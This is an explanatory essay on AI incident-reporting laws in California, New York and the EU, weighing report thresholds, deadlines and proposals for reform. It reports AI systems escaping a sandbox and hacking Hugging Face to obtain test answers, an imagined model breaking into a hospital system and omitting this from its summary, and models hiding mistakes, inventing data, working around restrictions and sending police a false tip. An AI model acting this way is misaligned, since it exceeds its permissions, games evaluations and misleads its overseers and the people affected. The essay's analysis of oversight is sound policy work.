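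NASA encourages people to file a report even when they are unsure whether they should. Its anniversary newsletter includes the advice "When in Doubt, Fill it Out!" A financial intelligence unit that gave banks this advice would make its own work nearly impossible. NASA can handle the extra reports because experts read every one, the accounts contain enough detail to sort, and an unimportant report takes only a few minutes. The ICO could likewise cope with callers who had nothing to report because an officer could establish this over the phone.

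A high volume of reports is therefore a problem for the recipient only when there are too many to sort. This can happen in aviation too. If reports doubled again and the budget stayed at $3 million, analysts would have to read faster, and alerts about urgent hazards might take longer to issue. Members of the public suggested in 2025 that NASA use language models to summarise reports, though one warned that automated processing would damage safety if it could not guarantee anonymity. NASA says it is considering better processing techniques if it can find the money.

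## Laws that require AI developers to report incidents

Laws require AI developers to tell governments about some failures of their models, much as companies must tell regulators about data breaches. California has required such incident reports since January 2026. That July, OpenAI's models escaped from a test and hacked another company, and a state official later said the hack fell below the threshold for a report. So far, these laws seem more likely to produce too few reports than too many.

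### What developers must report

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, covers models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. The developer of such a model must report any "critical safety incident" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services. Four kinds of event count:

1. Someone accesses, changes or copies the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it responds) without permission, and this results in death or bodily injury.
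2. A catastrophic risk materialises and does harm. The law defines such a risk as one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.
3. The developer loses control of the model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. The model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk".

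The developer has 15 days from discovering the incident to report it. If someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell the police or another suitable authority.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same definition but gives developers only 72 hours to report, starting when they determine that an incident has happened or know enough to reasonably believe that one has. The governor signed the final version in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois has enacted a similar law, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with the other two.

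One of two reporting duties in the European Union's AI Act, set out in Article 55, requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". This duty has applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine developers since August 2026. A serious incident is one that directly or indirectly leads to a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, a breach of fundamental rights law, or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. A voluntary Code of Practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, sets deadlines of two days for reporting disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for most other harms.

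The other duty, in Article 73, requires providers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to report incidents to national authorities. The European Commission's *AI Act* (2025), a notice about its draft guidance, gave August 2026 as the starting date. But the EU has since moved to postpone the rules for high-risk systems, to December 2027 for many of them, so Article 73 probably has little practical effect yet.

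| | California | New York | European Union (Article 55) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force | Starts 1 January 2027 | In force |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services | AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate |
| Deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the Code |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

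The American penalties for failing to report apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Smaller developers of frontier models must also report incidents, but neither state can impose these penalties on them if they don't.

### A break-in at a hospital

Suppose that in February 2027 an engineer at a large developer asks one of its released models to collect public information about hospital software. A website blocks the model. The model finds a password that someone left online, uses it to enter the booking system of a hospital in Lyon, and copies the information. It accidentally crashes the system for six hours, and its summary for the engineer doesn't mention the break-in. The hospital postpones an operation, and the patient has a stroke the next day. The developer finds out on a Friday evening, when the hospital calls.

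Two of the American categories clearly don't apply, because nobody accessed or changed the model's weights and the harm is far below 50 serious injuries or $1 billion in damage.

It is harder to tell whether the developer lost control of the model, because neither state defines "loss of control". The model did something the engineer would have forbidden, but it never resisted an instruction and stopped when it finished. Even if this counts as loss of control, doctors may need months to work out whether the postponement caused the stroke.

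The deception category is also hard to apply. The model was doing routine work, not taking a test designed to elicit deception. It may have hidden the break-in, or it may just have written a short summary that listed only its results. The lawyer must also decide whether one stolen password shows "materially increased catastrophic risk", and the law gives no scale for measuring that.

The European definition is easier to apply because it includes indirect harm. If the postponement contributed to the stroke, the developer probably has to report it. A developer that signed the Code would also have to consider the five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches, and it would struggle to argue that crashing a hospital's booking system was trivial. The two-day deadline is less likely to apply, since a six-hour outage is not irreversible.

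A cautious lawyer might well file a report in New York by Monday evening. The report can be short, the developer can amend it later, and New York does not penalize unnecessary reports. Not reporting the incident in California would then be riskier, because New York may share the report with other government bodies. The shortest deadline may therefore influence what developers report everywhere.

In both states, the form must ask why the incident qualifies, which discourages unnecessary reports. The developer in the example would have to write that it lost control of its model, causing an injury, or that the model deceived it in a way that made a catastrophe more likely. A lawyer who expects the patient to sue would be reluctant to put either in writing. The Commission has tried to reduce this fear. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission has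 made clear that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

### Whether regulators could face a flood

In Takáts's model of bank reporting, a firm reports if the fine it expects for not reporting exceeds the cost of a report. Suppose the authorities have a 10% chance of discovering an unreported incident, and a report costs $20,000 in staff time. California's maximum fine is $1 million, so the expected fine for not reporting an incident that legally qualifies is at most $100,000. At that maximum, a developer that cared only about money would report any incident it thought had more than a 20% chance of qualifying.

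The calculation is very different in Europe, where a developer with a worldwide turnover of €20 billion can be fined up to €600 million. If a report costs €20,000 and the chance of discovery is still 10%, the developer would report anything with more than about a 1 in 3,000 chance of qualifying. The Commission is unlikely to impose the maximum fine for an honest mistake, so the real threshold should be much higher. But if these laws lead to defensive reporting, it will probably start in Europe.

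Even then, very few companies train such models. If ten developers each reported 50 doubtful incidents a year to the same office, it would receive about two reports per working day, which a small team could read and follow up. New York sensibly charges large developers a share of the office's costs, so if reports increase, the office can hire more people without asking taxpayers for the money.

Only a much broader duty to report would cause a flood of reports. Suppose a developer's models carry out ten million tasks a day and do something unauthorised in one task in 100,000. If the law required a report each time, that developer alone would file 100 a day, most of them about something like a deleted temporary file. Software could write these reports at almost no cost, as Amazon's software did when it reported matches in the company's training data.

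Members of the public can also report incidents to California and New York, and they have less reason than developers to be careful. For example, a chatbot user who thinks the model lied to them could report it as deception. To limit the burden on staff, both states require them to review developers' reports but make reviewing the public's reports optional.

Duplicate duties burden developers more than regulators. The break-in in Lyon could lead to reports to two states and the AI Office, but each office would receive only one report from the developer. The hospital might also have to send its own data-breach notice. Both states may let developers follow a federal reporting rule instead of the state one if the federal rule is at least as strict in substance, though New York would still require a copy. Neither state accepts a report to the other as a substitute. In Europe, the draft guidance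 on high-risk systems addresses overlaps with other reporting duties, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins.

### The hack that California's law did not cover

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well AI agents could carry out cyberattacks. It had switched off the classifiers that normally block such work and confined the agents to a sandbox, a computing environment without internet access. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) describes how the agents used a previously unknown software flaw to reach the internet. The agents then hacked Hugging Face, a public platform for AI models and datasets, to get the answers to the test. According to Mission Local, about 700 agents took part in the attack.

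KQED reported that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI traced it to its own testing. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI said on 21 July that its agents were responsible.

Three of the four American categories could not apply, because they require physical injury or catastrophic harm. Arnold and Llerena thought the fourth, deception, was arguable. The agents had cheated on OpenAI's test after escaping its restrictions, but it was unclear whether they had tried to hide this. The test was meant to measure hacking skill on a specific task, not to elicit an attack on a real company. But with no injuries and limited financial damage, it would be hard to show that the hack demonstrated a materially increased risk of catastrophe.

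In August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but then asked California to strengthen it, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

This is strong evidence that the threshold is too high. A law that mostly covers events with dozens of victims gives officials little new information, since no developer could keep such an event secret. Reports of near misses would be more useful, just as aviation authorities would have learned more from the United crew that narrowly missed the mountain than from another account of the TWA crash.

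Lowering the reporting threshold would not be enough, because the developer controls nearly all the evidence. To judge how worrying the Hugging Face hack was, officials would need to know how hard the sandbox was to escape, what instructions the agents had and whether OpenAI had seen similar behaviour before. They would also want to know how long OpenAI took to notice. An American report can leave all of this out, because it needs only the date, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, the reasons the incident qualifies and whether it involved the developer's internal use of the model. Arnold and Llerena want regulators to have powers to investigate, partly because nobody can list all the right questions before an incident happens.

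A developer can also avoid learning things it would have to report. SB 53 requires large developers to send the state a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, normally every three months. A developer that assesses this risk less thoroughly has less to report. Arnold and Llerena warn about this incentive and recommend minimum standards for the assessments.

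SB 53 partly addresses the problem by requiring large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, which must include how they respond to critical safety incidents. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has a section on detecting, investigating and externally reporting such incidents. The state can fine developers that don't follow their frameworks, which makes a careful framework enforceable but also gives developers a reason to promise as little as they can.

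Employees are another source of evidence. SB 53 bans retaliation against staff responsible for managing these risks if they tell the state attorney general about a violation or a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also let these employees raise concerns anonymously inside the company. But an engineer who knew about the Hugging Face hack might have doubted that the law protected them, because the hack was apparently not a reportable incident and injured nobody.

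There seem to be no published counts of the incidents developers have reported. California's reporting page, Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, explains how to file but gives no totals. California must produce annual summaries starting in January 2027, and New York must start a year later. If California has received only two or three reports, it may have trouble describing them usefully without revealing which company sent each one.

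### What OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed

Developers have disclosed some incidents that the American laws probably do not cover, although in one case outsiders reported the incident first. On 4 September 2026, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective published an account of roughly 17,000 posts on DSEwiki, a German software developers' wiki that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that the researchers reconstructed the deleted pages from the wiki's edit history. The next day, OpenAI acknowledged that its agents had written to outside websites and that it had not publicly disclosed this.

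On 16 September, OpenAI published reports of six more incidents. They happened during training or evaluation and included attempts to hide mistakes, make up data and act without permission, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*. OpenAI also promised to publish such reports regularly (Global News, *OpenAI reports 6 more AI “misalignment” incidents after Hugging Face breach*, 2026) and introduced an internal process for reporting safety issues (Fried and Sabin, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, 2026).

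OpenAI's new disclosure policy covers unauthorised actions, attempts to evade oversight and unapproved coordination between AI systems. The policy is much broader than SB 53, which would cover a model that hid a mistake only if it also showed a materially increased risk of catastrophe.

The timing suggests that OpenAI disclosed more partly because outsiders had embarrassed it. Fear of publicity can therefore make a developer more open once people know it has kept something quiet, though it presumably makes the developer less open before then. OpenAI's reports, like pilots' voluntary reports, can't show how often such incidents happen.

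On 9 October, Anthropic similarly disclosed that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use, including on some sites run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic described the impact as minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. The police system marked the tip as spam, so it probably wasted little of detectives' time. The police still called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

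Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act would have required a report about the tip, because it injured nobody and, if Claude deceived anyone, it deceived the police rather than Anthropic. Better monitoring of Claude's actions would have helped, but a shorter reporting deadline might not have made much difference, because deadlines are counted from when the developer learns about an incident.

The Philadelphia police most needed to know, but neither state law requires a developer to tell a website's owner when the developer's model has misused the site. Such a duty would be worth adding, with some limits, since an agent can visit thousands of websites in a day and few owners want to hear about each failed login. Lawmakers could restrict it to cases in which a model got past an access control, changed something or submitted false information.

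Anthropic's disclosure also shows why another developer might keep quiet. Anthropic searched for these incidents and published them, and the police publicly rebuked it. A developer that never checked its records would have avoided the rebuke. Arnold and Llerena warn that as long as reporting is mostly voluntary, companies that offer information will face more scrutiny than those that don't.

### Proposals for better incident reports

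A broader duty to report, with a short form, is the proposal most likely to increase useful reports. Arnold and Llerena would require a report when an incident is likely to change what governments or the public understand about the risks. This could include unexpected behaviour, signs of advanced ability in biology or hacking, and failures of security. Theft of a model would count even if nobody was hurt. The Hugging Face hack would easily have qualified.

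"Unexpected" is a vague word, and nearly every new model surprises its developers in some way, so a cautious lawyer might report every surprise. To limit the burden, Arnold and Llerena propose asking for little information about most incidents and more about the worst ones, and letting regulators adjust the rules as they learn which reports are useful. Regulators should have that power, because Dutch authorities needed to scrap a blacklist rule that had produced hundreds of thousands of mostly useless bank reports. New York's new office can make rules. California's law is less flexible. Its Department of Technology must review three of the law's definitions every year, but not the definition of "critical safety incident".

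*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) also calls on California to make sure that enough information about serious incidents reaches the government. It lists how that information is sorted among the design choices that will shape how the state manages AI risks for years. The state will need people who can recognise the one important report among many, and it would be better to hire them before broadening the duty to report.

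Confidentiality could make developers more willing to report. California and New York already exempt incident reports from public records requests. Arnold and Llerena also propose letting developers anonymise reports or combine several into one, and replacing some urgent reports with periodic ones. For serious incidents, a developer could send a brief notice immediately and follow with the details after dealing with the problem. In the hospital example, the lawyer could tell New York about the crash on Monday without having to decide whether the model was deceptive.

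Anonymity won't hide much when only a handful of companies build such models. A report about agents that escaped a sandbox and hacked a model-sharing platform would identify OpenAI without naming it. The exemption from public records requests also offers limited protection, since a court could still order the developer to hand over its own documents. Secrecy also keeps outside experts from asking questions about an incident, and Arnold and Llerena themselves credit such experts with many of the best questions about the Hugging Face hack. Regulators could lessen this problem by publishing a detailed account once the developer has fixed the flaw.

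Waiving penalties for developers that report incidents, as regulators do for pilots, would probably achieve little in the United States. A pilot can lose a licence, while a large developer risks a fine of $1 million. The developer is likely to worry more about lawsuits and press coverage, and a state regulator can't protect it from those.

A common form would be a modest improvement. The Commission has a template for the most capable models, while California and New York ask for the same four pieces of information. If all three used one form, the developer would write only one report about the hospital. But Amazon's reports to NCMEC show that a badly designed form can mislead everyone who relies on it. On a good form, the developer would state whether a person had confirmed the facts, whether the model had affected anyone outside the company and whether it had told those affected. Developers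 would still have to decide which incidents qualify, because the laws define them differently.

A shared clearing house could go further by collecting reports from every developer and sending out warnings, as NASA does for pilots. If one developer's agents escape through an unknown flaw in common software, others that use the software need to know quickly, and a report kept in a state office in Sacramento won't warn them. Arnold and Llerena similarly argue for sharing reports with the federal government, close allies and companies that have the same vulnerability. The AI Act already allows the EU to exchange confidential information with other countries that sign suitable agreements.

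The main objection is that a central collection of unfixed flaws at the leading AI companies would be extremely valuable to a hostile government, and FinCEN's experience in November 2026 shows that intruders can get into government systems. Developers would also worry that rivals could learn their secrets from the warnings. Limiting the warnings to the name of the affected software and how to fix it would avoid much of this, but would leave out the details of the model's behaviour that safety researchers most want.

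If the body that runs the clearing house can fine developers, they will have their lawyers write the reports. Without that power, it may struggle to get answers when a developer's first account is vague. American aviation avoids this choice because NASA takes the reports and the FAA can still investigate using radar data. AI regulators have no equivalent data, so they would need some independent access to developers' records, perhaps through outside auditors, before they could safely rely on a body that can only receive reports.
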